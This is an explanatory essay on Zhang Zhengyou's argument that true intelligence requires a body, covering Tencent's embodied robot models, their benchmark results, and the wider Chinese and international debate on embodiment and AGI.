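# Zhang Zhengyou's view that general intelligence needs a body

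## Who Zhang Zhengyou is and what he has said

Zhang Zhengyou (张正友) is a computer scientist who works on computer vision and robotics. He is chief scientist of Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging app WeChat, and director of its robotics laboratory, Robotics X. In July 2026 he argued publicly that even the most capable AI systems lack something essential because they have no body, so they can't act on the physical world and correct themselves based on what happens.

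Zhang's argument bears on a larger dispute over whether AI can reach human level mainly through language. His claim is narrower than saying that human-level AI is impossible without a body, though it is easily mistaken for that.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) call it hypothetical in *China's Embodied AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Researchers disagree about whether physical skill counts. In a review that Hannas and colleagues quote, Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin treat embodiment as either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition. If it is part of the definition, AGI needs a body by definition, and a machine without one doesn't qualify however well it reasons.

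A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text. Developers have extended many of these models to images, sound and video.

Embodied intelligence (具身智能) is the intelligence of a system that perceives and acts through a body and learns from interacting with its surroundings. *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a survey from Tianjin University by 郝, 汤 and 郑, defines it as a form of intelligence in which an agent develops cognition, reasoning and practical competence through real-time physical interaction. A chatbot wired to a pair of motors would have a body but would not meet this definition unless it also learned from using it. The opposite is disembodied intelligence (离身智能), the intelligence of a system that processes data but has no body to act with.

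These share the idea of a closed loop, in which a system perceives, acts, senses the result and corrects its next action. A robot lifting a wet glass, for example, locates it with a camera, closes its fingers, detects through fingertip sensors that the glass is slipping, and tightens its grip before it falls. *VLA 架构下的智能体演化*, by 张, 谢 and colleagues, describes the essence of embodied intelligence as a closed loop of perception, cognition and action, and traces the idea to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 1991. Software can also correct itself by results, as when an AI agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Zhang's complaint concerns the loop that passes through the physical world.

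### From camera calibration to robots

Zhang earned his first degree, in electronic engineering, from Zhejiang University in 1985 and then moved to France. According to a speaker's biography from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, he received a doctorate in computer science from the University of Paris XI in 1990, held a post at INRIA (the French national institute for computer science), and moved in March 1998 to Microsoft Research, where he came to manage a group on multimedia, interaction and communication.

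Zhang made his name with a method of camera calibration that dates from his first year there. Calibration means finding a camera's own geometry, such as its focal length and lens distortion, which a computer must know to recover real positions from a flat image. Older methods required expensive apparatus, such as two or three planes set at right angles. The method in Zhang's *A Flexible New Technique for Camera Calibration* (1998) needs only a flat pattern, which the user shows to the camera in at least two orientations. Either the pattern or the camera can move, and nobody has to measure the motion. The computer solves a set of equations for a first estimate, then adjusts it to make the observed images as probable as possible. Zhang presented the method as a step that took 3D computer vision out of the laboratory and towards real use. It won the IEEE Helmholtz Test-of-Time Award in 2013,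 according to China Daily's *Zhang Zhengyou* (2023). IVMSP 2026's *Zhengyou Zhang*, a biography for a signal-processing workshop, puts the citations to his papers at more than 76,000.

Tencent announced its Robotics X laboratory in March 2018. TechNode's *Tencent launches Robotics X to prop up its AI and robotics* (2018) reported that Yao Xing, then a vice president of the company, had described robots as a link between the virtual world and the real one. Tencent had not yet named a head for the laboratory at the time, but KrASIA's *Tencent establishes Robotics X Lab mapping out plan for Tencent AI Lab* cited a report that Zhang had left Microsoft after 20 years and would probably join. Zhang built the laboratory from scratch and has also directed Tencent's AI Lab. Tencent Tech's *Tencent’s First T17 Scientist* records that he was the first researcher to reach the top grade of the company's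 technical ladder.

Zhang took up robots in 2018, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so he was not responding to the success of language models. But the date doesn't show that he already held his present view. The laboratory's early results concerned movement and balance. In November 2020 it showed Jamoca, a four-legged robot that could cross a course of raised posts of uneven height and spacing, and a wheeled robot that kept itself upright. 环球网's *机器狗走梅花桩?自行车能自平衡?* described the laboratory's purpose at the time as building a carrier and connector from the virtual world to the real one. That purpose involves bringing digital abilities into physical machines, but leaves open whether those abilities are deficient without the machines.

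Since 15 November 2024 Zhang has also directed the Futian Laboratory in Shenzhen, formally the Guangdong provincial laboratory for embodied intelligence. Tencent runs it jointly with the IDEA research institute, and it studies robots for the places where people live, according to 凤凰网's *前优必选联席CTO廖洪涛入职腾讯* (2026). In July 2025 the two laboratories released Tairos, a platform that lets robot makers use Tencent's models as the "brain" of their own machines. Tencent does not sell robot bodies. Zhang has compared the choice to that between iOS and Android, with some companies building the whole robot themselves and Tencent supplying a platform to many. In January 2026 Unitree, one of China's best-known robot makers, agreed to put Robotics X's planning and perception models into its main robots for use in tourist sites, shopping malls and showrooms, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Technology and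 Tencent Robotics X Lab Form a Strategic Partnership*.

Zhang therefore has a commercial interest in his view. If chatbots lack what a robot needs, robot makers have a reason to buy it from a laboratory like his. This doesn't count against the view, but it is a reason to look at when and where he has stated it.

### The speech of 18 July 2026

The main occasion for Zhang's remarks was the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, a large annual event for industry and government. He spoke on 18 July 2026 at a Tencent-hosted forum on AI applications to introduce products: three models for robots and two pieces of agent software. *2026WAIC丨让具身智能听懂人，腾讯一次发布三大具身基座模型* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (*Yangcheng Evening News*), is the fullest account.

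According to 羊城晚报, Zhang said that today's smartest AI is in essence still a "brain in a vat" (缸中之脑). The phrase comes from a thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank and fed artificial signals, which philosophers use to ask how anyone could know that the outside world is real. Zhang used it to mean a mind cut off from a body. Such AI, he said, is good at logical reasoning, producing text and answering questions, but it lacks a closed loop of direct interaction with the physical world. He said that it therefore may not truly understand where objects are, how they are arranged in space and what can be done with them, and that it has difficulty acting in a changing environment while taking in feedback and adjusting in time. Locating objects in space is close to the problem he worked on in 1998.

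He then said that language "does not equal the whole of cognition" and is only one channel through which intelligence is expressed. True intelligence (真正的智能), he said, requires connecting language, vision, spatial cognition, control of the body and feedback from the environment, and it has to be proven in a closed loop of perception, body and action. He presented the new products as steps from disembodied to embodied intelligence, and from separate modules to one whole.

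These statements vary in strength. His statement that today's AI has no loop through the physical world is a plain description when applied to a chatbot. Zhang hedged his remark about understanding with 未必 ("not necessarily"), which leaves room for a model that grasps space without a body. Only his sentence about true intelligence states a requirement, using the verb 需要 ("needs").

Tencent's (2026) English release about the conference drops that verb and presents a milder thesis than the audience in Shanghai heard. In the release, Zhang says that true intelligence "emerges when" the same five elements work together. Read strictly, the Chinese sentence makes their connection a necessary condition, while the English one makes it sufficient or merely describes what usually happens. The English keeps some of the force by adding that these capabilities "must be tested" in a continuous loop, but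 it omits the brain in a vat and refers to moving beyond "isolated digital intelligence".

The Chinese wording seems deliberate. The next day, the business news service Yicai published *对话腾讯张正友* (郑, 2026), which reports Zhang giving journalists the brain-in-a-vat passage in almost identical terms. He was probably working from a prepared text. That makes the passage good evidence of the position he wanted on record, though the two reports then hardly count as independent evidence of it.

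### Whether he has said that AGI needs a body

In the speech and the interviews around it, Zhang speaks of "true intelligence". He does not use the term AGI or say that it requires a body. The claim that "AGI is impossible without embodiment" is an interpretation of his remarks. It assumes that by "true intelligence" he means AGI, and that the body he has in mind must be physical, so that controlling a simulated body in a simulated world would not be enough. Both assumptions are reasonable given his profession, but he has not stated either of them.

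In 2020 Zhang proposed what he called the Integrated Physical-Digital World, or IPhD, which joins AI with virtual and augmented reality, networked devices and the internet. The idea is loosely connected with general AI. Tencent Tech describes it as "a unified vision for general artificial intelligence" and lists the virtualization of reality, virtual reality, a holographic internet and intelligent agents as its research directions. The theme of joining the physical and the digital recurs in 2026, but the 2020 programme does not include the claim that intelligence falls short without a body.

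Other Chinese scientists have been far more explicit than Zhang. Hannas and colleagues collected statements on embodiment from leading figures in the field, not including Zhang, and several of them call it a path to AGI.

### When the robots will come, and how safe they must be

Zhang is more cautious about the practical prospects than his criticism of chatbots might suggest. Zheng's report for Yicai, *Humanoid Robot Sector Awaits Its ‘iPhone Moment,’ Tencent Executive Says*, covers an interview he gave during the same conference a year earlier, in July 2025. Asked about a breakthrough product, he said the field had not yet reached the stage of the first brick-sized mobile phones, let alone the iPhone. He pointed out that plenty of people used those phones in the 1990s even though they were clumsy and very expensive, whereas most humanoid robots were still in research or collecting data.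 He nevertheless had "no doubt" that such robots would enter every household within his lifetime, after they had spread through particular industries and their cost had come down, but he did not say in what year.

By July 2026 robots at the conference were sorting goods, mixing drinks and playing table tennis. Two years earlier, many had stood still or hung from ropes. Zhang told 郑 and other reporters that embodied intelligence had still not reached large-scale use, and that manufacturers had converged on similar machines for similar jobs because they were all still looking for a place where robots could be useful. He also said that robots, unlike language models, do not yet have a settled basic technical design. In 2025 the industry had united behind vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and an instruction and output movements. A year later it was talking about world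 models, which predict how a situation will change, but had not agreed on how to build one.

His standard for deploying robots depends on where they will work. In a *Beijing News* interview reported on 21 July (韦, 2026, *WAIC观察｜从展台到产线，具身智能还差几步*), he accepted that AI can work in the physical world while it is still imperfect. Some factory jobs involve few kinds of object in orderly surroundings, and a model with broad prior training can adapt to them with a modest amount of extra data. For homes he asked for 100% safety, which the robot's physical form and intelligence must both guarantee. In 2025 he had named cost as the obstacle to household robots. A year later he emphasized safety, which is harder to achieve because producing more robots lowers prices but does not by itself guarantee that they won't injure anyone.

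He often returns to the example of elderly care. He wants more companies to enter the field and ranks it among the hardest applications his laboratory is pursuing. Gripping an object somewhat too firmly matters little in most industrial work, but he told 郑 that it is unacceptable for a robot to crush an old person's bone while helping them stand. Part of the difficulty is speed. According to 韦, Zhang put the delay of touch feedback at about 1 millisecond and that of vision at 15 milliseconds at best, while a VLA needs about 100 milliseconds for each decision. If a robot stumbles while holding someone, roughly a hundred touch signals could arrive before the model produces a decision. The limbs must therefore react without waiting for the model, and engineers still have to work out how to combine signals that arrive at such different rates.

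## The argument, and the robots built on it

Zhang's argument starts from a remark about language and ends with a demand on intelligence in general. He delivered it as a run of statements, but they fit together in four steps:

1. Language expresses cognition but is not all of it.
2. A model that has learned mainly from language and has never acted may therefore lack a grasp of physical space.
3. Such a model also has trouble adjusting as conditions change, because the results of its actions never come back to it.
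4. True intelligence must therefore connect language with perception and action, and must prove itself in a physical loop.

The opening claim is hard to deny, since people tie their shoelaces without being able to say how. But language can still convey a great deal about the world it describes. A sentence that places a cup on a saucer to the left of a spoon describes a layout, and a model trained on billions of such sentences might recover much of how objects sit in space. Many current models also learn from images and video. The claim about space therefore holds only if a model can learn something by acting that it can't learn from words and pictures, and Zhang gave no separate argument for that.

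The point about adjusting combines two problems. A chatbot with no sensors or motors can't respond to a moving object, but an engineer can fix that by connecting some. The other problem is whether the model would then respond well, which depends on its abilities and can only be settled by testing.

### Three meanings of "needs a body"

On one reading, a system can acquire general intelligence only by acting through a body and learning from what happens. This is an empirical claim, and it would count heavily against it if a model that learned only from recordings handled unfamiliar objects well the first time someone connected it to a robot.

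The claim can also be read as a definition, in which general intelligence includes control of a body, much as Wang and Sun's review allows. No experiment can refute a definition, so the dispute is then about how to use a term. Under this definition, someone who becomes completely paralysed no longer has general intelligence, though on any ordinary view they are still intelligent.

The remaining possibility is that an AI needs a body so that people can verify its intelligence. A model without a body might understand space, but nobody could be sure until it had acted.

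Zhang's words best support the verification reading. 羊城晚报 quotes him as saying that the connected abilities must "undergo verification" (接受验证) in the loop. In the same sentence, he lists control of the body among the things true intelligence has to connect, which gives some support to reading his view as a definition of intelligence. He does not explain there how a system becomes intelligent, and he comes closest to doing so with the verb "emerges" in Tencent's English release.

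Even if every model on sale today lacks a grasp of space, that doesn't show that a model needs a body to have one. It would also have to be true that a model can gain that grasp only by acting. Today's models might instead lack it because they have seen too little video or trained on the wrong tasks, and a model without a body might be able to overcome either problem.

### An object slipping from a grip

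Zhang's figures for the speed of sensing show what the loop does for a robot. He put touch at 1 millisecond and told 郑 that vision takes perhaps 30 milliseconds, rather than the best case of 15.

To illustrate with an example that isn't Zhang's, suppose an object slips free of a robot's fingers. Starting from rest, it falls a distance *d* = ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. It falls about 0.005 mm in 1 millisecond and about 4.4 mm, or 900 times as far, in 30 milliseconds. By the time a VLA has made one decision, after 100 milliseconds, the object has fallen 49 mm and has probably left the hand. This calculation compares delays but doesn't predict when a robot would drop something, because in a real slip friction slows the object at first and the motors take time to respond to a signal.

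The numbers are a good reason to use touch sensors and a fast circuit to act on their signals, but they don't settle anything about understanding. A person watching a glass slide off a tray understands what is happening but may be too slow to catch it. A simple circuit that tightens a gripper whenever a sensor detects slipping could save the glass without any knowledge of glasses.

### Layers, prediction and the division of work

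The usual remedy for a slow model is to put a faster controller beneath it. Zhang told 韦 and other reporters that he expects this layered design to last, even as the models inside each layer change, because it is close to the structure of the human brain. The model's delays are arguably a better reason for the design than the comparison with the brain.

His main criticism of VLAs is that, unlike world models, they can't predict what an action will lead to. For example, a robot that has to take a cup from under a stack of plates could use a world model to compare the results of pulling the cup out and lifting the plates first. A plain VLA outputs a movement without comparing options, and that movement may be a bad one if its training included few such stacks. Zhang also sees the two approaches converging, as developers add prediction to VLAs and connect world models to action.

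Tencent also describes its approach as a loop. In November 2025 Yao Yizhao, a vice president of Tencent Cloud, spoke of closed-loop interaction among perception, learning, action and planning, according to 环球网's *腾讯云姚一兆* (2025). Zhang's formula of perception, body and action leaves out learning. A loop that includes learning is a way to acquire skill as well as to test it.

Three models share the work. 羊城晚报 explains them by analogy with the brain:

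- Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 is the "right brain", which interprets images, space and scenes.
- Hy-Embodied-RxBrain-1.0 is the "brain" proper, which plans and imagines future states.
- Hy-Embodied-VLA-0.5 links the "cerebellum" to the body and turns goals into continuous movements that it can correct.

Two pieces of agent software, Apexio and TairosAgent, coordinate them.

### VLM-1.0: learning about space from pictures

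According to the technical report *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the developers built the perception model by joining a vision encoder to Hy3-A3B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, roughly 3 billion of which are active at each step. They then trained it on three levels of skill: understanding the current scene, judging what a single action would change, and planning or recovering over a long sequence of actions.

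Most of this training consisted of answering questions about images and videos, with no physical action. Examples included how far away a point is, which part of an object a gripper could pull, and why a robot's attempt failed. During reinforcement learning, the model received rewards for answers that matched a stored solution. When the task was to point at something, the reward decreased with distance from the correct spot.

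For navigation, by contrast, the developers let the model move through simulated homes and make its own wrong turns, and at each position they recorded what a shortest-path planner would do next. The model thus learned from situations its own mistakes had produced, but its body, like the homes, existed only in software.

VLM-1.0 averaged 65.6 out of 100 across 38 benchmarks. Qwen3.6-A3B, a general-purpose model with a similar number of active parameters, averaged 61.2 when Tencent ran it on the same tests. VLM-1.0 led by 4.9 points on understanding the current scene but by only 1.4 on long sequences and recovery, the area closest to Zhang's complaint about adjusting. The general model scored clearly higher on some tests, including OpenEQA, a set of questions about an agent's surroundings (73.2 to 63.1).

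The developers also ran VLM-1.0 in a closed loop in simulated buildings. It followed route instructions successfully 57.9% of the time, against 57.5% for the best rival. When given only the type of object to find, it succeeded in 38.3% of searches, against 36.1% for Qwen3.6.

These results count against the claim that a system can learn to understand space only by acting physically. Tencent used mainly labelled pictures to improve its model's scores on the things Zhang listed: positions, spatial relations and usable parts of objects. Zhang could reply that answering questions about a drawer is different from opening one, though that reply relies on the verification reading.

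### RxBrain: planning in words and pictures

RxBrain addresses the lack of prediction. Zhang is the corresponding author of its technical report, *RxBrain* (2026), by Liang, Chen and colleagues. The model writes the next step of a plan, generates a picture of how the scene should look afterwards, takes that picture as input as if it came from a camera, and writes the following step. The words describe the order and logic of the task, and the pictures show the physical states it should produce. Zhang compared this to a high-speed bridge between the two halves of the brain.

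To train it, the team collected 50,177 hours of video from robots, hand-held grippers, simulations and cameras that people wore as they worked. Software divided the video into steps, each with an image from before the action, an image from after it and a description. A checking model rejected about a quarter of the steps, leaving 21.5 million.

In the team's own planning test, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did most of the scoring, RxBrain scored 0.68 out of 1. The best rival, an agent built on Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano, scored 0.52. RxBrain was better at planning in language than at depicting the physical result, scoring 0.78 for its written steps and 0.52 for its pictures of the goal. Its overall score fell from 0.69 on two-step plans to 0.55 on eight-step plans, as errors in the early steps carried over into later ones.

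RxBrain compares less well on the team's question-and-answer test, which draws on real robot recordings. It scored 72.7 overall, while Qwen3.5-4B, a general vision-language model, scored 78.1. Qwen3.5-4B was well ahead on spatial reasoning (89.8 to 73.9) and on recovering from errors (96.0 to 72.7). RxBrain was better at judging whether a task had succeeded and at planning over several rounds, and it beat Qwen3.5-4B on all six public tests of 3D and multi-view understanding. Specialised training on video of physical tasks evidently helps with some spatial problems, but a general model can already be strong on others.

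Liang and colleagues then gave RxBrain a component that outputs movements and tested it on real robots. In 100 trials of each task, it succeeded 97% of the time at setting a table, 95% at folding glasses into a case, and 68% at opening a bin to throw away rubbish, an average of 87%. Two VLAs from the American company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, averaged 68% and 82%. All three models were trained on the same robot data, but RxBrain also received planning labels for it. Its lead over π0.5 was about 15 successes in 300 trials.

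RxBrain did this without large-scale pre-training on robot actions. The model lagged on questions about robot work but did some of that work well in physical trials, which the question test could not have shown. This supports Zhang's argument for using a body for verification. But much of the model's training used the recorded actions of other bodies, which suggests that a system can learn many consequences of actions from recordings. Recordings mostly show what the demonstrator chose to do, however, and a robot that acts for itself will get into situations that no demonstrator did.

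### VLA-0.5: learning from hands, then from failures

In *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), a project that Zhang co-supervised, Lin, Huang and colleagues first trained the movement model on demonstrations by people. The people did household jobs with grippers attached to their fingers while a motion-capture system tracked each gripper to within a millimetre. The team gathered more than 10,000 hours of these demonstrations, covering 70 tasks, and used no other data to pre-train the model's movements. The model predicts how the gripper should move, and separate software controls the robot's joints, so developers can transfer the model between machines. To prepare one robot arm to put a hair tie into a small compartment, the team used 300 more hand-held demonstrations, lasting 1.2 hours in all, and nobody had to steer the arm to produce training data.

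On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, VLA-0.5 succeeded 90.9% of the time in clean scenes and 90.1% in randomized ones. The closest competitor reached 90.5% and 89.3%. The human demonstrations contributed little to this result. Removing the model's memory of recent images lowered its score in clean scenes to 88.8%, and removing the demonstrations as well lowered it to 88.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute the small effect to the gap between real recordings and simulated scenes. On real robots, they found that the demonstrations had a clearer benefit at delicate moments, such as pinching the slider of a zip.

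The last stage of training comes closest to the loop Zhang describes. The robot attempts a task, and a human operator steps in when the robot makes a mistake. The system returns to an earlier point, stores the robot's failed movements, and records the operator's correction from the same starting point. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the correction and less likely to repeat the failure. After three rounds, the robot succeeded in 99% of trials at inserting bottles, 99% at capping a pen and 98% at plugging in a USB connector. DAgger, an older method that learns from the corrections but not from the failed movements, reached 93%, 88% and 86%.

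Physical failures therefore supplied useful information that successful examples lacked. But a person decided what counted as failure and showed the robot what to do instead, so the robot was not yet learning from its failures by itself. The gains were also in particular tasks. Lin and colleagues did not study whether the model can perform tasks it was not trained for, because they consider their data too limited to show that it can.

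One small experiment shows what contact can add. A Unitree humanoid lifted two boxes in turn and put the lighter one in a basket. The lighter box's position changed from trial to trial, so the robot had to compare the forces it measured while holding each box. The team had to add force inputs to the model for this task, because the standard VLA-0.5 receives camera images, an instruction and the position of its grippers, but no touch signal. Without a faster layer beneath it, the standard model could detect the slipping object in the earlier example only through its cameras.

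### Data and the Tairos platform

Zhang told 郑 that robots need four kinds of training data and that developers must combine them. 韦 reports the same four as a pyramid, with internet video at the bottom, then first-person video of people handling things, then data from hand-held or wearable devices, and at the top recordings of people operating real robots by remote control. Zhang said quality always comes first. He expects the need for remote-control data to shrink as models generalize better, and the need for the two middle layers to grow.

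He forecasts a smaller role in training for the robot's own body than his speech might suggest, because the two layers he expects to grow record human bodies. The team already pre-trained VLA-0.5 this way, but for some tasks they still used remote-control data to adapt it to a particular robot.

Tairos gives robot makers these models and agents, along with tools for mapping, communication inside the robot, and adapting the software to different hardware, according to Tencent's *TAIROS Open Platform for Embodied Intelligence*. In separate pilots, a Unitree robot works as a guide at the Dunhuang Mogao Grottoes exhibition centre and an EngineAI robot works as an assistant in a Shenzhen shop. Tencent announced on the download page for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) that it had released the weights of all three models and more than 2,000 hours of the hand-held demonstrations.

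Guiding visitors and helping shoppers probably require more talking and moving than careful handling. Touch matters more for Xiaoliu (小六), a demonstration robot that gives massages. According to 羊城晚报, Tencent recorded massage technique with force, touch and vision sensors, then used reinforcement learning to reproduce the path and pressure of the hands.

### A body for a language model

羊城晚报 reports that all three embodied models come from Hunyuan, Tencent's general foundation model. RxBrain and VLA-0.5 descend from an earlier vision-language model that Tencent presented in *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026). The largest version of that model averaged 67.0% on 22 benchmarks, compared with 63.6% for Google's 2025 model Gemini 3.0 Pro. VLM-1.0's developers say they aim to transfer "the broad intelligence developed in the digital world" to agents that act in the physical one.

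In Zhang's terms, Tencent has taken a brain out of its vat and given it a body. This is consistent with his claim that language is one part of intelligence and has to connect with the others. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a system must acquire its intelligence through a body from the start, because the robots' models had learned from text and images what a fork is and how to divide a chore into steps before the robots ever moved. A defender of that idea could say that people with bodies wrote the text and took the pictures, so the models learned from embodied experience second-hand. But if models can learn that much second-hand, they may not need bodies of their own to learn it.

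The published scores can't show how much of the robots' ability comes from each source. To measure what parts of VLA-0.5 contribute, Lin and colleagues removed its memory and the human demonstrations, but they kept the backbone derived from a language model. The main rivals, including Qwen, Cosmos and the π models, are also built on language and vision training. Tencent's comparisons therefore measure the effect of different designs and additional training on models with similar origins, rather than the difference between an intelligence that developed with a body and one that never had one.

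## Who agrees, who disagrees, and why

The dispute over whether AI needs a body still rests largely on argument. Zhang has many allies, especially in China, and some of them claim more than he does. His opponents can accept that cognition involves more than language, but they deny that a machine must act in the physical world to learn the rest.

### The case that AI needs a body

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023), of the Singapore research agency A*STAR, argue that a system needs a body both to achieve AGI and to convince people that it has. They grant that disembodied systems already match people at some intellectual tasks, but argue that general intelligence as a whole won't emerge without a body.

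Tan and Jaiswal argue, in part, that a system can't plan a feasible route unless it knows what makes a route feasible, such as the headroom and the weight the floor will bear. They reject the possible objection that AGI is only high-level reasoning and everything else is robotics. They say the same logic would exclude vision and language too, and that early AI research oversimplified its problems in the same way.

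They also argue that descriptions leave too much out. The statement that people can eat pork belly assumes that someone has cleaned and cooked it, and that the eater's health and religion allow it. Nobody could list every such condition. An explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually relies on other people having eaten similar bananas without harm.

These examples show that a general intelligence must know a lot about bodies, but not that it must have one. An architect can design a good wheelchair ramp without having used a wheelchair. The explanation about the banana relies on other people's experience, which people can pass on in writing.

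Tan and Jaiswal's claim about how AGI could be demonstrated is stronger. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, so recognising it will depend on expert judgement. Few experts concluded that AGI had arrived when computers mastered chess or when GPT-4 passed the American bar exam. Written tests of common sense would persuade some people, but they simplify the situations they describe. Tan and Jaiswal therefore expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI has successfully operated a robot through a long period of live, uncontrolled interaction. Even if they are right about what will persuade people, a system could be generally intelligent before it persuaded anyone.

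Zhang's demand for verification comes close to this second claim, but he has not made the first claim about AGI. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment also allows a virtual environment, so a simulated body might be enough to achieve AGI, though not to demonstrate it.

Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University name AGI as the goal. In a July 2023 explanation of terms for the China Computer Federation, which Hannas and colleagues quote, they describe research moving from "Internet AI", which learns from static data, to embodied AI, which centres on interaction with an environment. They say the lack of physical interaction in large models "has become a bottleneck on the path to AGI". This applies Zhang's complaint about the missing loop to AGI. But calling the lack of interaction a bottleneck is a weaker claim than saying AGI is impossible without it, because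 there may be other ways past a bottleneck.

Three weeks after Zhang's speech, the *People's Daily* published *具身智能，在物理世界中成长* (2026), an essay by Zheng Nanning, who directs the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Zheng compares embodied learning with an infant's. Infants start by touching, grasping, falling and trying again, before they have concepts or language. They learn the layout of space through vision and how objects respond through touch, and they correct their predictions by moving. He concludes that the body is part of the cognitive system as well as a tool for carrying out its commands.

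He calls today's large models agents "in a study" (书房中的智能体), an image close to Zhang's image of a brain in a vat. He argues that because they learn mainly from statistical correlations, they can make judgements that sound reasonable but fail in the physical world. An embodied system must learn stable links between actions and results.

Zheng Nanning thus goes further than Zhang in explaining how intelligence forms, though his essay never mentions AGI. The comparison with infants doesn't show that every learner must follow the same route. A baby can't read, so it has to start with its senses and limbs, whereas a language model starts with a vast written record. In an earlier article, *具身智能发展趋势与展望* (2025), Zheng and colleagues call embodied intelligence only "one of" the key paths to AI's goals and credit large language models with speeding up its development.

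### Embodiment in Chinese thinking about AGI

The view that embodiment leads towards AGI is mainstream in China. At the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, three years before Zhang spoke there, the Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi called embodied AGI the next step for large language models. Hannas and colleagues describe how the idea then spread through official policy. In October 2024 the national standards library issued a guide that grades embodied intelligence in stages, the last of which, G5, is AGI. The premier's annual report to the legislature first mentioned embodied intelligence in March 2025, and the Communist Party's Central Committee made it a development target that October. The number of Chinese research papers on the subject rose continuously from the second quarter of 2023 and spiked two years later.

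Chinese scientists differ on how necessary embodiment is. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls it "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, counts it as one of three paths to AGI, alongside brain emulation and large models trained on data. The neuroscientist Pu Muming expects a language model to serve as a robot's brain, which is close to what Tencent has built. Hannas and colleagues chose these statements to illustrate a consensus, so we can't infer from them how many Chinese researchers disagree.

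The policy also has an economic motive. China wants useful robots whether or not they lead to AGI, and Hannas and colleagues point out that its officials and scientists see no conflict between building useful robots and pursuing AGI. Even the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, literally means something like "general-use" AI. So a city can fund a robot park without taking a position on whether general intelligence needs a body.

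Hannas and colleagues favour broader approaches to AGI than enlarging language models, but they caution that "embodiment per se will not lead automatically to AGI", a point they attribute to the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber. They add that it is hard to tell how much of China's work will speed up AGI and how much will only produce more capable robots. Zhang could accept Riesenhuber's point, since a body could be necessary for true intelligence without being enough to produce it.

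### The case for learning from text

The linguist Yuan Yulin, of the University of Macau and Peking University, argues in detail that language models can reach AGI. Yuan (2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？*, compares such a model to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In his analogy, text is the shadow of a world that people have handled and described, and a model trained on enough of it can rebuild an approximate picture of that world.

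Yuan tests the idea on tables. In Chinese, the same phrase (坐在桌子上) can mean sitting at a table or on top of it. When eight men share one table in a story, readers assume that they are on stools around it. When a man at a theatre breaks the rules by doing this although there is a bench, readers understand that he is on top of the table. Telling these apart takes knowledge of what tables are for, and Yuan argues that other sentences supply it. He picked 33 of the first 500 sentences containing the word for "table" in a Peking University corpus. From these, a reader can learn that tables have legs and drawers, that they are made of wood, stone or iron, that hitting your head on one raises a lump, and that a vase can fall off when somebody knocks the table. He expects thousands of sentences to cover nearly everything people know about tables.

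Yuan already knew what a table was when he chose the sentences, so the exercise shows how much information text contains but not that a model extracts it.

Yuan applies the same reasoning to sensations. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy argued in 2024 that when a model produces the sentence "I am hungry", the sentence does not describe a real sensation, because the model has no body. Yuan largely agrees, but adds that a model can still learn what causes hunger, how it affects people and how to talk about it. He compares the model to a person born blind who learns from conversation that grass is green.

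Researchers who built the technology have made a similar case. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict the next word has to learn a model of the world, because text is a projection of the world and accurate prediction requires understanding what produced the text. He therefore thought next-word prediction might lead to AGI and beyond. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2024 that a model can't predict even the first word of a good answer without understanding the question, though he accepted that models don't understand concepts the way people do. Yuan recounts a puzzle Hinton gave GPT-4 about a house with blue, white and yellow rooms, in which yellow paint fades to white within a year. GPT-4 correctly answered that an owner who wants every room white in two years needs to repaint only the blue ones.

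Sutskever's argument works best for knowledge that people write down. People describe fading paint, but they rarely describe how firmly to hold a wet glass, so learning this would do little to help a model predict their words. Yuan concedes that the world a model rebuilds from text is approximate and sometimes distorted, that much human knowledge isn't verbal, and that training on video therefore matters.

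Yuan's position bears directly on Zhang's opening claim about language. He accepts, at least for argument's sake, that language may be a tool for communicating rather than thinking, but still concludes that language models can reach AGI. He thinks the knowledge people have put into text is what matters, whatever role language plays in their thought.

### Simulated bodies and models that learn from video

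Between these camps, some researchers hold that AI must interact with an environment, but the environment can be artificial. According to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that AI systems should run embodied simulations in virtual worlds to acquire physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has built Tong Tong, an experimental AI "child" that passes through developmental stages by interacting with its surroundings. Hannas and colleagues list Tong Tong among the simulators that count as embodied AI, since Chinese researchers use the term for both virtual and physical systems.

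Xue Shaohua and Liu Xiaoli (2024), in *The Grail Quest*, explain that video games appeal to researchers who take this route because games supply endless situations in which events have consistent causes, and a player that fails can start again without penalty. OpenAI's VPT and DeepMind's SIMA learned to play as people do, by watching the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Xue and Liu distinguish the game, a simulator outside the agent, from the world model that the agent should develop inside itself. Success in the game helps robots only if that internal model also works under real physical laws.

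Zheng Nanning calls realistic simulation a training ground for embodied systems, but he says engineers still have to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. If simulated training, such as the navigation practice Zhang's laboratory ran in simulated homes, transfers well enough to the real world, a system could learn mostly in software and use the physical world mainly to check the result. Zhang's point about verification would still apply, but a physical body would no longer be necessary for learning.

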